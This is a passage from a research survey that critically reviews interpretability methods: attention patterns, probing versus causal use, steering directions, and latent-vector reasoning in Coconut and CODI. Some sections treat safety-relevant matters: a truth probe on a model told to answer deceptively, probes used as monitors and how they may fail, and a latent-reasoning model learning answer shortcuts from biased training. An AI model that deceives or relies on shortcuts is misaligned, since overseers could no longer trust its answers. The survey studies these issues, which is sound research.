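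Models with ordinary, trainable attention also learned widely varying attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models from 40 random starting points and compared their attention on the same sequence, using the sum of squared differences. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy. The average difference between two models was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 between random patterns.

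When the first layer passed on only type and depth, as the theorem assumes, the average difference fell to 0.24 with one way of representing the brackets. The theorem still permits many patterns in this case, but training from different starting points found similar ones. Changing the learning rate or the representation still produced different patterns. Much of the variety seems to come from the problem of mixing again, because first layers are otherwise free to rearrange information before the second layer attends to it.

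The proof assumes ideal models, and the trained models fell short of that. Wen and colleagues' second theorem covers nearly optimal models, but for brackets like those in the experiments it requires a squared error below $10^{-39}$, which no real training run will reach. The models trained in the standard way were often far from balanced, and they did much worse on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets than on the short ones they had learned from. Adding a training objective that encouraged balance improved their accuracy on long sequences.

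English is not a bracket language, and Wen and colleagues don't deny that readable patterns can emerge. Clark and colleagues' heads for determiners and objects are good examples. But the bracket models show that we can't infer from the lack of such a pattern that a variable doesn't encode something. A variable may encode the subject perfectly well even if its attention never singles out the subject.

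### Which features direct attention

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, studied what makes a head single out a word in two sizes of Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. Each feature of a sparse autoencoder adds a fixed direction to the hidden state when it is active. Passing these directions through the next layer's query and key matrices gives every feature a query and a key in each head. Applying the usual attention formula to features instead of words then simulates how one feature would divide its attention among all the others. Liu and Deng looked for query specialists, which give more than 95% of their simulated attention to ten other features, and key hubs, which receive more than 25% on average from the ten features that attend to them most. A feature qualified if it met the threshold in at least one head.

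This calculation uses only the model's parameters, so Liu and Deng checked it by intervention. They chose a text on which a feature was strongly active, set the feature to zero, and measured the change in the relevant head's attention. For comparison, they did the same with a non-specialist feature that was active at the same position and wrote a vector of similar length. The median effect of zeroing a query specialist was 43 to 2,161 times as large as for its comparison feature, depending on the model and layer. For key hubs, it was 9 to 37 times as large.

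The largest ratios are probably partly due to comparison features that had almost no effect, but the direction of the result was very consistent. Query specialists had the larger effect in at least 93% of pairs in every test, and key hubs in at least 88%. Researchers can therefore use parameters alone to identify features that change where a head attends.

Many of these features have no obvious meaning. Liu and Deng counted a feature as semantic if it pointed to a coherent group of tokens, such as different forms of "freeze". About a quarter of the features in the Gemma models met their criteria. In most layers of those models, semantic features had lower attention scores than the others, but in Llama's early layers, features that recognise particular input tokens could have higher scores. A head that appears to attend to subjects may therefore be responding to a feature that matches no grammatical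 category.

The experiments measured changes in attention but not in the head's output, which also depends on the value vectors. Some key hubs could even be attention sinks. In Felhi's model, $z_1$ might attend to "woman" because the word's key marks it as the subject, but receive a value vector that encodes only that the subject is singular.

One could test for this by replacing "woman" with "man" in some sentences and with "women" in others, and keeping only the cases in which $z_1$ gives the new word about as much attention as it gave "woman". If "women" changes the value of $z_1$ and "man" does not, then $z_1$ attends to the subject but encodes only its grammatical number.

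## Whether models use what probes can read

Even if a probe predicts the subject accurately from $z_1$, the decoder may take the subject from another variable. People who treat a probe's success as a sign that the model uses the information usually assume that a network trained to predict text would not keep information it doesn't need. Two experiments from 2020 gave reasons to doubt this.

### Properties that cannot help

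Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether models encode a property that is useless for their task. The task was to read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They filtered a large dataset to keep only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varies in these pairs, so representing it doesn't help a model do the task. For comparison, they trained the same kind of model on an equally large random sample of all the pairs. They repeated the experiment for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object.

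The table shows how accurately a probe predicted each property from the sentence vectors of a BiLSTM that averaged its hidden states. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Trained where it varied | Trained where it was constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The probes could not have memorised which words go with which label, because the relevant words in the test sentences never appeared in the probes' training sentences.

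Much of the information came from the models' initial word vectors, which were pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% in the BiLSTM trained on the full dataset. The amount of information that remained was still about the same whether or not the property could help with the model's task.

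They also built an artificial task in which a model had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings, so its presence was unrelated to the answer. A probe could still detect the *c* well above chance, though less well when the model's vectors were smaller. A model with spare capacity may therefore encode information that it doesn't use for the task.

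These experiments show that a model doesn't necessarily use what a probe can decode, but they don't show that the ordinary models ignored tense. Holding tense constant makes it useless for the task but doesn't train the model to discard it. The filter was also imperfect, since its tense labels matched those of the standard probing data only 89% of the time.

### Removing what the probe reads

A more direct test is to delete the property from a trained model and measure the damage. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with INLP, one of the deletion methods that Canby and colleagues later evaluated. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the property and then removes the part of each hidden state that the classifier reads. For a single direction $w$, this is

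$$h'=h-\frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

so that $w\cdot h'=0$ for every state. A new classifier may still find the property along other directions, so INLP repeats the two steps until a classifier does no more than one point better than always guessing the most common label. Elazar and colleagues then passed the altered states to BERT's output layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

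Deleting any part of a hidden state may harm the model's predictions, so they also deleted an equal number of random directions for comparison. The table gives results for BERT's last layer when the word to be predicted was visible in the input. Before any deletion, BERT predicted that word correctly 94% of the time. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed |
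|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The clearest evidence that models use what probes can read is for the 12 parts of speech. Removing them lowered performance by 32 points, whereas removing the same number of random directions lowered it by fewer than five. Probes decoded phrase boundaries easily, but removing them did not lower performance.

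The evidence that BERT uses dependency labels is much weaker than the drop from 94% to 7% suggests. Each of BERT's hidden states has 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing random directions lowered accuracy almost as much. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 4.7% after either kind of removal. They still conclude that dependency information is important for predicting words, but by their own criterion the masked experiment is no evidence for this.

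They also report almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage from removal. We can infer little from this, because they tested only six properties and removed anywhere from 22 to 738 directions. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that a property can be decodable without the model using it.

Even that result is specific to one layer and one kind of input. With the word masked, removing information about the starts and ends of phrases lowered performance by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. Removing it from the middle layers had a larger effect. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in its middle layers and keep them in later states, where a probe can still find them although the output layer barely uses them.

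The main objection to amnesic probing is that removing a property also removes whatever correlates with it. In the earlier example of men and guitars, deleting the directions that predict "a man" could make the decoder get the object wrong even if it never used those directions for the subject. Elazar and colleagues tried to check for this by attaching a small learned vector that identified the correct label to each altered state, then retraining the output layer. For the 12 parts of speech, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 97.3%. For dependency labels it reached only 73.8%, so the deletion had removed other information too.

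As the researchers acknowledge, a full recovery in accuracy doesn't prove that the deletion removed nothing but the label. The retrained layer may use the label to compensate for the loss of something else. Retraining with the labels improved accuracy by three or four points even when nothing had been deleted. In the masked experiment, removing part of speech lowered accuracy by 66 points for determiners but only 9 for nouns. English has few determiners, so knowing that a word is one nearly identifies it, and deleting the category is hard to distinguish from deleting the word.

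INLP can also remove too little, because it deletes only what a linear classifier can find. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The later layers had recovered most of the information from what INLP left behind. If an intervention leaves behaviour unchanged, the model may therefore still have information about the property in a form it can use.

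### Why the best direction for reading may not be the best for changing

Deletion and steering with a probe both assume that the model encodes a property along the probe's directions. But those directions also depend on the noise in the hidden states.

Take hidden states of two numbers, for singular and plural subjects. On average, the first number is higher by 1 for plural subjects, and the second is the same for both. The difference between the class means is therefore $\Delta\mu=(1,0)$. Within each class, both numbers have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The linear direction that best separates the classes, the Fisher discriminant, multiplies $\Delta\mu$ by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

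$$w\propto\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu=\frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.8\\-0.8&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\propto\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

The second number alone contains no information about the subject, yet the best reader gives it a large negative weight because most of the variation in the first number also appears in the second. Subtracting 0.8 times the second number from the first cancels much of the noise. The class means stay one unit apart, but the standard deviation within each class falls from 1 to 0.6. If the classes are normally distributed, AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.88.

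Suppose that later layers use only the first number to choose the verb. Adding a vector of length 1 along $(1,0)$ raises that number by 1. An equally long vector along $(1,-0.8)$ raises it by only 0.78 and lowers the second number by 0.62, which may disturb something unrelated. The mean difference, $(1,0)$, is then the better direction for steering. But if the later layers subtract 0.8 of the second number from the first, the vector along $(1,-0.8)$ has 1.28 times the effect of the one along $(1,0)$. Which case applies depends on what the rest of the network does with the hidden states, so it can't be determined from their geometry alone.

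### Reading and steering at the same side effect

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Earlier comparisons had mostly set one probe against the mean difference. They instead measured probing and steering along a whole family of directions between the two:

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

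Here $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives a direction close to the best reader, and a very large one gives the mean difference. In the two-number example, $\lambda=1$ gives $(1,-0.4)$ and $\lambda=10$ gives about $(1,-0.07)$.

Stronger pushes also have larger side effects, so Sadeghi and Becker compared the steering effects of each direction at strengths where the side effects were equal. They measured the side effect as the average KL divergence between the model's next-word predictions with and without steering on neutral Wikipedia sentences. They steered for truthfulness, which should make true answers more likely than false ones, and for the sentiment of Yelp reviews.

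| | Best probing direction | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC as a probe | 0.96–0.98 | 0.60–0.89 |
| Steering effect, truthfulness | 0.21–0.64 | 1 |
| Steering effect, sentiment | 0.99–1.11 | 1 |

The steering effects are relative to the mean difference, and the ranges cover the three models. For truthfulness, the best probe steered the models poorly. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two seemed to steer 27% to 56% better. When Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for probing and steering, that gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third.

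In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best probing directions did. In a sweep over ten layers, the best region for steering was at or beyond the best region for probing in 59 of 60 cases. Directions that disturb Wikipedia sentences equally may not disturb the answers equally, and these probes were computed from a formula rather than trained. Still, the results make it hard to treat a weak steering effect as evidence that a model ignores a concept, because another direction for the same concept at the same layer may work much better.

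Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions between models with linear maps fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probes. The transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the model's own mean differences, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by Sadeghi and Becker's preset criteria. The tendency still suggests that being able to read a concept in the same way from two models is weak evidence that changing it would affect both alike.

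### Directions that later layers respond to

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain such differences by splitting the effect of a small push into three factors. They measure a concept by the total probability of the words that express it. If $v$ is the push and $J$ the matrix that converts a small change in the hidden state into changes in every word's raw score, the change in the concept's probability is approximately

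$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\times\;\sigma_p(r_c)\;\times\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r_c,Jv)$$

The vector $r_c$ has a 1 for each word that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other word. The standard deviations $\sigma_p$ and the correlation are taken over the vocabulary, weighted by the model's current probabilities $p$.

The first factor, capacity, measures how much the push changes the output, whether or not the change involves the concept. The second, responsiveness, depends on how likely the concept already is. If the concept's words have a total probability of 0.5, responsiveness is 0.5, but if their total probability is 0.001, it is about 0.03. The third, alignment, indicates whether the push favours the concept's words over others, and it can be negative.

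Shafran and Geva compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor, across four models and 50 concepts. Low capacity reduced the steering effect by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. When alignment was low, the push could suppress the concept. The factors also varied with context. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", a push towards "green" had about three times as much capacity at the last position as at earlier ones. But it was much better aligned at the word "green", seven positions before the answer, and the estimated effect there was 3.2 times as large. A single steering experiment may therefore fail because it used the wrong position or prompt.

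Capacity was effectively concentrated in between 23 and 47 of the several thousand directions in each hidden state. Ordinary probes don't account for this because they are trained only for prediction. Shafran and Geva therefore trained probes that could use only the 128 directions with the most capacity for each concept. They scored steering by how strongly the text expressed the concept and how fluent it remained. The median score improved by 118% for Gemma, 57% for Qwen, 23% for Mistral and 17% for Llama, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

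Ordinary probes had evidently put much of their weight on directions that later layers barely respond to, although nearly the same information was available in directions that affect those layers more. The restricted probes often steered no better than the simple mean difference, so their practical advantage is limited. High capacity shows that the output would change if the state moved in that direction, but states may hardly vary in that direction on normal text, so high capacity doesn't establish that the model ordinarily uses it.

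This kind of sensitivity can also change while decodability stays high. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the training loss's gradient fell within the directions used by probes in two small Pythia models, and corrected the figure using probes trained on random labels. For part of speech in the larger model, this share peaked early in training and then declined, although the probe did not get worse. The share first peaked before the probe's fastest improvement for 11 of 12 properties in one model and 9 of 12 in the other. They removed nothing from the models for this comparison, so the decline may not mean that the models used part of speech less.

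### A truth probe taken apart

A probe may also combine parts that affect the output with parts that do not. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a linear probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B with an AUROC of 0.98. The model, instructed to answer deceptively, answered either "True" or "False". Removing the probe's whole direction from the hidden state changed 18.1% of the answers, so at least part of that direction affected them.

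They used a sparse autoencoder to split each hidden state into a sum of feature directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its activation $f_i$. The probe's score then splits up in the same way:

$$w\cdot h\approx\sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i)$$

They ranked the 16,384 features by how closely $d_i$ aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly small changes in each activation would affect the choice between "True" and "False". The top 100 features of the two rankings had 12 in common, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance. But the other 88 features closest to the probe were not among the 100 to which the answer was most sensitive.

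Tiwari and colleagues then removed 16 features at a time. The shift in the last column is relative to the probe's normal score.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

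The features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's score three times as much as the features high in both rankings, but changed only half as many answers. This supports the claim that the angle between a feature and a probe is a poor guide to whether the model uses the feature.

The first row complicates the paper's title. Tiwari and colleagues chose those features by training a mask to reproduce the probe's score, without using any information about the model's answers. Yet removing them changed almost as many answers as removing the whole direction. The mask took activations into account, which matters because a feature with an alignment of 0.9 contributes nothing to the probe's score on texts where its activation is zero, while one with an alignment of 0.2 and an activation of 10 contributes 2. Once the researchers accounted for activation as well as alignment, the probe's features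 were a good guide to what affected the output.

The answers also changed mostly in one direction. On 800 statements, removing the features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Before the removal, the model answered "True" to 89% of the statements. Making "False" more likely by the same amount for every statement would produce this pattern by changing the borderline answers, whether or not the model used information about each statement's truth. The experiment shows that the features influence the answer, but it is weaker evidence that the model uses them to distinguish true statements from false ones. It also covers only one model and one layer.

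### Events that are still to come

Probe results are especially easy to over-interpret when they predict future events, because this can look like planning. Before steering stories towards social events, Jung and colleagues tested how far ahead probes could predict the types of events. They had four models write 2,000 stories, and another language model marked 23,355 events as changes within a character, between characters, or in the world around them. At the end of each event, linear probes predicted the types of the events that followed. In all four models, the probes did better than predictions based on the types' overall frequencies for at least four events ahead.

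Later events can also be predicted from the text so far, though, without access to the model. A story that has just set up a quarrel, for example, will probably contain more social events. Jung and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of classifier on two vector representations of the text alone. The hidden states gave significantly better predictions than both only for the next event, by 0.04 to 0.09 in average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that rewards ranking the right cases first. For later events, the probes may have relied on constraints already visible in the text, so their success is not good evidence of a plan.

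In the steering experiment on OLMo, adding the probe's direction at 16 times its normal spread raised the average share of social events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. At 32 times, the share rose by 26 points and fell by 33. The other two types of event also changed, so the steering was not selective. Steering had failed on Gemma, although its probes were the most accurate of the four models. At high strengths, either adding or subtracting the direction reduced Gemma's share of social events, and its stories broke down. Sadeghi and Becker could steer a different Gemma model, which makes it more plausible that the choice of direction or layer caused the failure.

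### When a probe is enough

Someone who only wants to detect a property does not need evidence that the model uses it. Ravichander and colleagues make a similar allowance for sentence vectors reused in another system, where a probe can show what information is available, however it got there. In privacy work, a successful probe is enough to show that information can be recovered. A failed probe is less reassuring, because a stronger classifier might succeed.

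A monitor does have to be accurate on the cases it will be used on. If it detects the property through a correlated feature, as many of Klein's accurate probes did, it may fail when the two no longer occur together. It should also do better than signals that are easier to compute. Sadeghi and Becker used a probe to flag questions that a model probably could not answer, and steered the model towards "I don't know" only on those questions. In LLaMA, this cut the loss of correct answers from 7 points to 2 while keeping 65% of the benefit on uncertain errors. Measuring the model's uncertainty about the first word of its answer worked better for LLaMA, but not for the other two models.

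Evidence that a model uses the information a probe reads may still help in choosing a monitor that lasts. If the model needs that information to produce the monitored behaviour, the behaviour is less likely to occur without the signal the probe detects. If the information is incidental, further training could remove it or change its form without affecting the behaviour. None of these experiments tested how long a probe stays reliable during further training.

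A probe alone cannot show why a model produced an output, or what would happen if someone removed a property the probe detects. Suppose a probe can predict applicants' gender from the hidden states of a hiring model. This shows that the states could leak gender, but not that gender affected anyone's score. To test for discrimination, a researcher would have to change the gender in otherwise identical applications and compare the scores. To remove the effect, the researcher would also have to find the directions in the hidden states through which gender affects the score, and these may not be the ones that predict gender best.

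## Evidence from models that reason in latent vectors

In most of the experiments so far, researchers had to choose which hidden states to study. Latent reasoning models make that choice easier, because their designers set aside a few positions for vectors that replace written reasoning. Researchers can look for readable patterns in these vectors, then remove or replace them and see whether the answer changes. Felhi's ADVAE also had explicit latent variables, but they only summarised a finished sentence, while these vectors are meant to help the model reach an answer.

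### Coconut and CODI

Take an invented problem: a shop has 3 boxes of 4 pens and sells 2 pens, so how many are left? A model that reasons in words writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 2 = 10", and each word it writes goes back into the network as input. Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, leaves out the step of choosing a word. It feeds the hidden state from the last layer straight back as the next input:

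$$h_t=F\big(E(x),e_1,\dots,e_t\big)_{\text{last}},\qquad e_{t+1}=g(h_t)$$

$E(x)$ is the question as word vectors, $F$ is the transformer, and $e_1$ to $e_t$ are the latent vectors so far. In Coconut, $g$ leaves the hidden state unchanged, while other designs use a learned layer for $g$. After a fixed number of these steps, the model returns to writing words. The appeal, as *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) explains, is that a vector could in principle keep several possible next steps open, whereas choosing one word discards whatever else the hidden state represented.

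Coconut trains a model in stages. At first the model writes out every reasoning step. Latent vectors then replace the first step, then the first two, and so on, while the model writes out the remaining steps. Training scores only the written words, so nothing specifies what the vectors should contain.

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the original results with GPT-2. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, Coconut scored 34.2%, compared with 42.0% for written reasoning. On ProsQA, which requires following chains of statements about made-up categories, Coconut scored 96.3%, compared with 77.7% for written reasoning.

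CODI, which Zhenyi Shen and colleagues introduced in 2025, compresses written reasoning into latent vectors by self-distillation. The training signal for the version that uses vectors comes from the same model's processing of written steps.

The designers of both models reported readable patterns. Hao and colleagues thought Coconut searched a graph breadth-first, keeping several branches open and gradually favouring those that led to the target. In CODI, intermediate results such as the 12 in the pen problem seemed to appear in the vectors.

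### The same patterns without the mechanism

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested whether these patterns depend on the mechanisms that supposedly produce them. They trained Coconut, CODI and several control models on each task. One control, the placeholder model, followed Coconut's training stages but filled the latent positions with learned tokens that are the same for every question, so no hidden state was fed back. Another, mixed-stage Coconut, kept the feedback but drew 30% of its training steps from other stages. They also included plain GPT-2 and a GPT-2 trained to reason in words.

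To look for the search pattern in ProsQA, they stopped the model after $k$ latent vectors, inserted the word "Every", and measured the probability of each category $k$ links from the start. Coconut's top candidate was correct on 63.8% of questions with zero vectors and 92.9% with four, and its probabilities became more concentrated. In the placeholder model, the share rose from 65.1% to 97.3%. In mixed-stage Coconut, it fell from 90.7% to 70.9%, even though that model still feeds its hidden states back. The figures for four vectors come from only 182 questions, since few of the graphs are deeper.

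The training stages probably explain much of this. A model that has learned to write the third step after two latent positions will tend to name the category that begins the third step, whatever those positions contain. The model can also still attend to the whole question, so the candidates' probabilities need not come from the vectors.

For arithmetic, Aswal and colleagues used the logit lens, which passes a hidden state through the model's output layer as if the model were about to write a word. They checked whether the resulting word matched an intermediate result in the written solution. CODI's match rate alternated between high and low from one position to the next (75.1%, 0.5%, 73.0%, 0.4%). But the match rate of the GPT-2 that had learned to reason only in words also alternated (51.6%, 7.1%, 40.6%, 10.3%) when the researchers forced it to use latent positions.

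The table compares how often intermediate results were readable, averaged over positions, with accuracy before and after the researchers removed the vectors. All figures are percentages.

| Model | GPT-2: readable | Accuracy | Without vectors | Llama 3.2 1B: readable | Accuracy | Without vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No task training | 0.4 | 1.4 | – | 30.7 | 7.7 | – |
| Written reasoning | 28.2 | 41.9 | – | 27.4 | 53.3 | – |
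| Placeholder | 62.1 | 26.4 | 21.4 | 58.2 | 26.8 | 3.9 |
| Coconut | 45.4 | 35.7 | 7.7 | 72.5 | 33.2 | 12.1 |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | 42.1 | 30.8 | 39.1 | 9.0 | 51.7 | 49.4 |
| CODI | 41.5 | 41.8 | 25.6 | 30.2 | 44.6 | 23.5 |

Among the GPT-2 models, the placeholder model had the largest number of readable intermediate results but the lowest accuracy of the four latent models. Among the Llama models, mixed-stage Coconut had by far the fewest readable results but was the most accurate of the four. Untrained Llama had about as many matches as CODI, so a 30% match rate in a Llama model is weak evidence of a scratchpad.

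One of the tests is biased against CODI, though. Aswal and colleagues checked whether the first vector matched the first written step, the second vector the second step, and so on. In every model, the match rate fell quickly for later vectors, which they take as evidence against an ordered scratchpad. But if CODI stores a result only at every other position, its second result would appear at the third vector, and the test would count that as a mismatch. Many problems also have too few steps for the later vectors to match anything.

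### Removing and restoring the vectors

The interventions gave different results for the two tasks. Removing Coconut's vectors lowered its score by 28 points on arithmetic in GPT-2 but by only 0.2 points on ProsQA, the task in which Hao and colleagues had seen the search pattern. CODI and the placeholder model also did equally well on ProsQA with or without their latent positions. Only mixed-stage Coconut did worse without them, by about four points, and this loss disappeared in Llama.

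On arithmetic, mixed-stage GPT-2 improved from 30.8% to 39.1% without its vectors. Its training may have preserved its ability to write out all the steps, so that without the vectors it went back to doing so, which works better.

The improvement doesn't show that the vectors had been idle. Aswal and colleagues checked this with causal tracing, restoring the vectors from the original run while the model processed a different question. They scored the recovery of the original output as

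$$\mathrm{IE}=1-\frac{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{patched}}}{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Each KL term is the average divergence of the next-word predictions from those of the original run. A score of 1 means full recovery, and 0 means none. On arithmetic in GPT-2, restoring all latent positions together gave the strongest recovery in Coconut, mixed-stage Coconut and CODI, while restoring any one position had a small effect. Mixed-stage Coconut therefore used its vectors when they were present, although it did better without them. On ProsQA, restoring the vectors had no visible effect in any of the models.

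Coconut's results were different on Llama. Restoring all its vectors on arithmetic problems had almost no effect, but removing them lowered accuracy from 33.2% to 12.1%. Perhaps the model needs something at those positions, or the extra computation there, but takes the numbers from the question. The placeholder model lost even more accuracy when the researchers removed its positions, although its inputs there were the same for every question.

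Aswal and colleagues also looked for the directions within each vector to which the answer is most sensitive. They collected the gradients of the loss with respect to a vector across many questions, and kept the fewest directions that accounted for 95% of their total squared size. With these directions as the columns of $B$, they rescaled that part of the vector:

$$h\leftarrow h+(\alpha-1)BB^\top h$$

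Setting $\alpha=0$ deletes this part, and values up to 100 amplify it. On arithmetic, deleting it lowered accuracy in every model, while deleting the same number of random directions had no effect. In GPT-2 Coconut, an average of 127 of the 768 directions met the threshold, and they held 37% of the vector's length. A random set of that size would hold about 41%, so the deletion didn't lower accuracy simply by removing more of the vector. This is good evidence that the model uses information in these directions.

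On ProsQA, deleting these directions made no difference, but strongly amplifying them changed more of Coconut's answers than amplifying random directions did. Aswal and colleagues conclude that the influence of latent vectors is a matter of degree. That is true, but these directions normally account for only 2.6% of the length of Coconut's vectors on this task, so multiplying them by 50 or 100 pushes the vectors far outside their usual range.

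They also suggest that influential vectors change more from step to step than weak ones. This was roughly true in GPT-2. In Llama, however, Coconut's vectors hardly changed during arithmetic, although removing them lowered the score by 21 points.

### Attention to latent positions

Attention did not reliably predict these effects. Aswal and colleagues measured how much attention the token just before the answer gave to the latent positions, averaged over all layers and heads. On ProsQA in GPT-2, Coconut and CODI gave their vectors little attention, which fits the finding that removing them had no effect. But the placeholder model attended to its latent positions and did not need them either. Even untrained GPT-2, which had never learned to use such positions, gave them significant attention.

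The opposite error occurred in Llama. Coconut and CODI attended little to their vectors on ProsQA and only slightly more on arithmetic, but both lost about 21 points on arithmetic without them. The averages may hide a few important heads, and later answer tokens may also attend to the vectors. Still, someone with only the attention weights would have drawn the wrong conclusion in both cases.

### Vectors that resemble written steps

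Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*. They describe latent vectors as compressed, faithful encodings of reasoning steps, and say the early vectors act as "critical causal hubs".

To compare latent and written reasoning, they averaged small groups of neighbouring latent vectors and used a rule of thumb to pair each average with one written step. They then trained a linear map to predict the model's hidden state at the end of that step. The map's output had a cosine similarity to the hidden state 0.61 higher than the unchanged latent vector did. When they passed the latent averages through the output layer, the top word matched the written step 38% of the time.

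These results show that the vectors are related to written reasoning, but the only baselines were the unmapped vector and random guessing. Hidden states often share a large common component, so a map could achieve high similarity by predicting roughly the same vector every time. A placeholder model would have been a much better control, since Aswal and colleagues found many readable numbers in theirs.

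Chang and colleagues also trained a function to decrease at every step from the question to the answer, and found that it did so in 99% of cases. They interpret this as a descent towards the solution. But to decrease at each step, the function only has to distinguish the positions, which may be possible without any information about the problem.

Their interventions are more informative. The last column gives the change in the log-probability of the target answer.

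| Intervention | Answers changed | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all latent vectors | 10.7% | −0.15 |
| Keep only the first | 8.7% | −0.12 |
| Rotate an early vector towards the answer | 21.5% | +0.85 |
| Move an early vector one gradient step towards the answer | 24.1% | +1.02 |
| Use another question's latent vectors | 2.5% | −0.05 |
| Use another question's written steps | 95.0% | −4.51 |

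Removing every vector left almost nine in ten answers unchanged and made the target answer only about 14% less likely. Keeping the first vector reduced the share of changed answers by only two percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with calling that vector critical.

Changing one vector had a larger effect than removing all the vectors, so the model responds to these positions. But Chang and colleagues chose the changes to make the correct answer more likely. The changes put helpful information into the vector, so their success doesn't show that the original vector contained it.

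The transplant is the most direct test of whether the vectors carry a plan, and it changed only 2.5% of answers. Chang and colleagues cite a directional score of 48.3%, compared with 30.0% for written steps, as evidence that the vectors bias the model towards the other question's answer. If this score counts how often that answer became more likely, 48.3% is about what chance would produce. They also report that edits based on their analysis improve accuracy in models of up to 8 billion parameters, which would make the edits useful even if the unedited vectors do not faithfully record the model's reasoning.

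### Three explanations of a null effect

If a researcher replaces the vector that should contain the 12 in the pen problem and the model still answers 10, the vector may never have contained the 12, or it may have contained the 12 but later layers did not use it. Later layers may also normally use the vector but be able to get the 12 from another vector or from the question, which is the redundancy problem again.

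Replacing the vector alone leaves all three explanations open, but other experiments can separate them. A well-controlled probe can test whether the 12 is in the vector. To test whether the model would use it, the researcher can supply a vector known to contain the right information and see whether the answers improve. To check for a backup, the researcher can replace the vector and hide the relevant part of the question at the same time.

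Zhang and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on logic puzzles and tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They swapped the reasoning tokens between questions and measured the change in accuracy. Swapping lowered accuracy by 19 to 50 points when the models used written reasoning, but with Coconut's latent vectors the change ranged from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 0.9. They conclude that the vectors are placeholders and that the base model does the reasoning.

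The swap changed between 8% and 23% of answers but didn't lower accuracy much. The models had learned to produce these vectors for logic puzzles, and many MMLU questions need knowledge more than a chain of steps. The vectors may therefore have contained nothing useful for MMLU, which would be little evidence about what they contain when a model solves a logic puzzle.

Zhang and colleagues also claim that Coconut encourages shortcuts. When C was the correct option in 75% of the training questions, about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with 30% after balanced training. In another experiment, they trained the model on questions with a passage that hinted at the answer. Its accuracy was close to 100% when the passage supported the right answer, 13% without a passage, and nearly zero when the passage supported a wrong answer.

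A model that reasons in words could learn the same habits from biased training data, so these results don't isolate the effect of latent vectors. Zhang and colleagues point out that errors caused by misleading passages rose from 20% to nearly 100% after the first pass through the data, when latent vectors entered the training. But by then the model had also seen the misleading pattern twice.

### Chess vectors that hardly depend on the board

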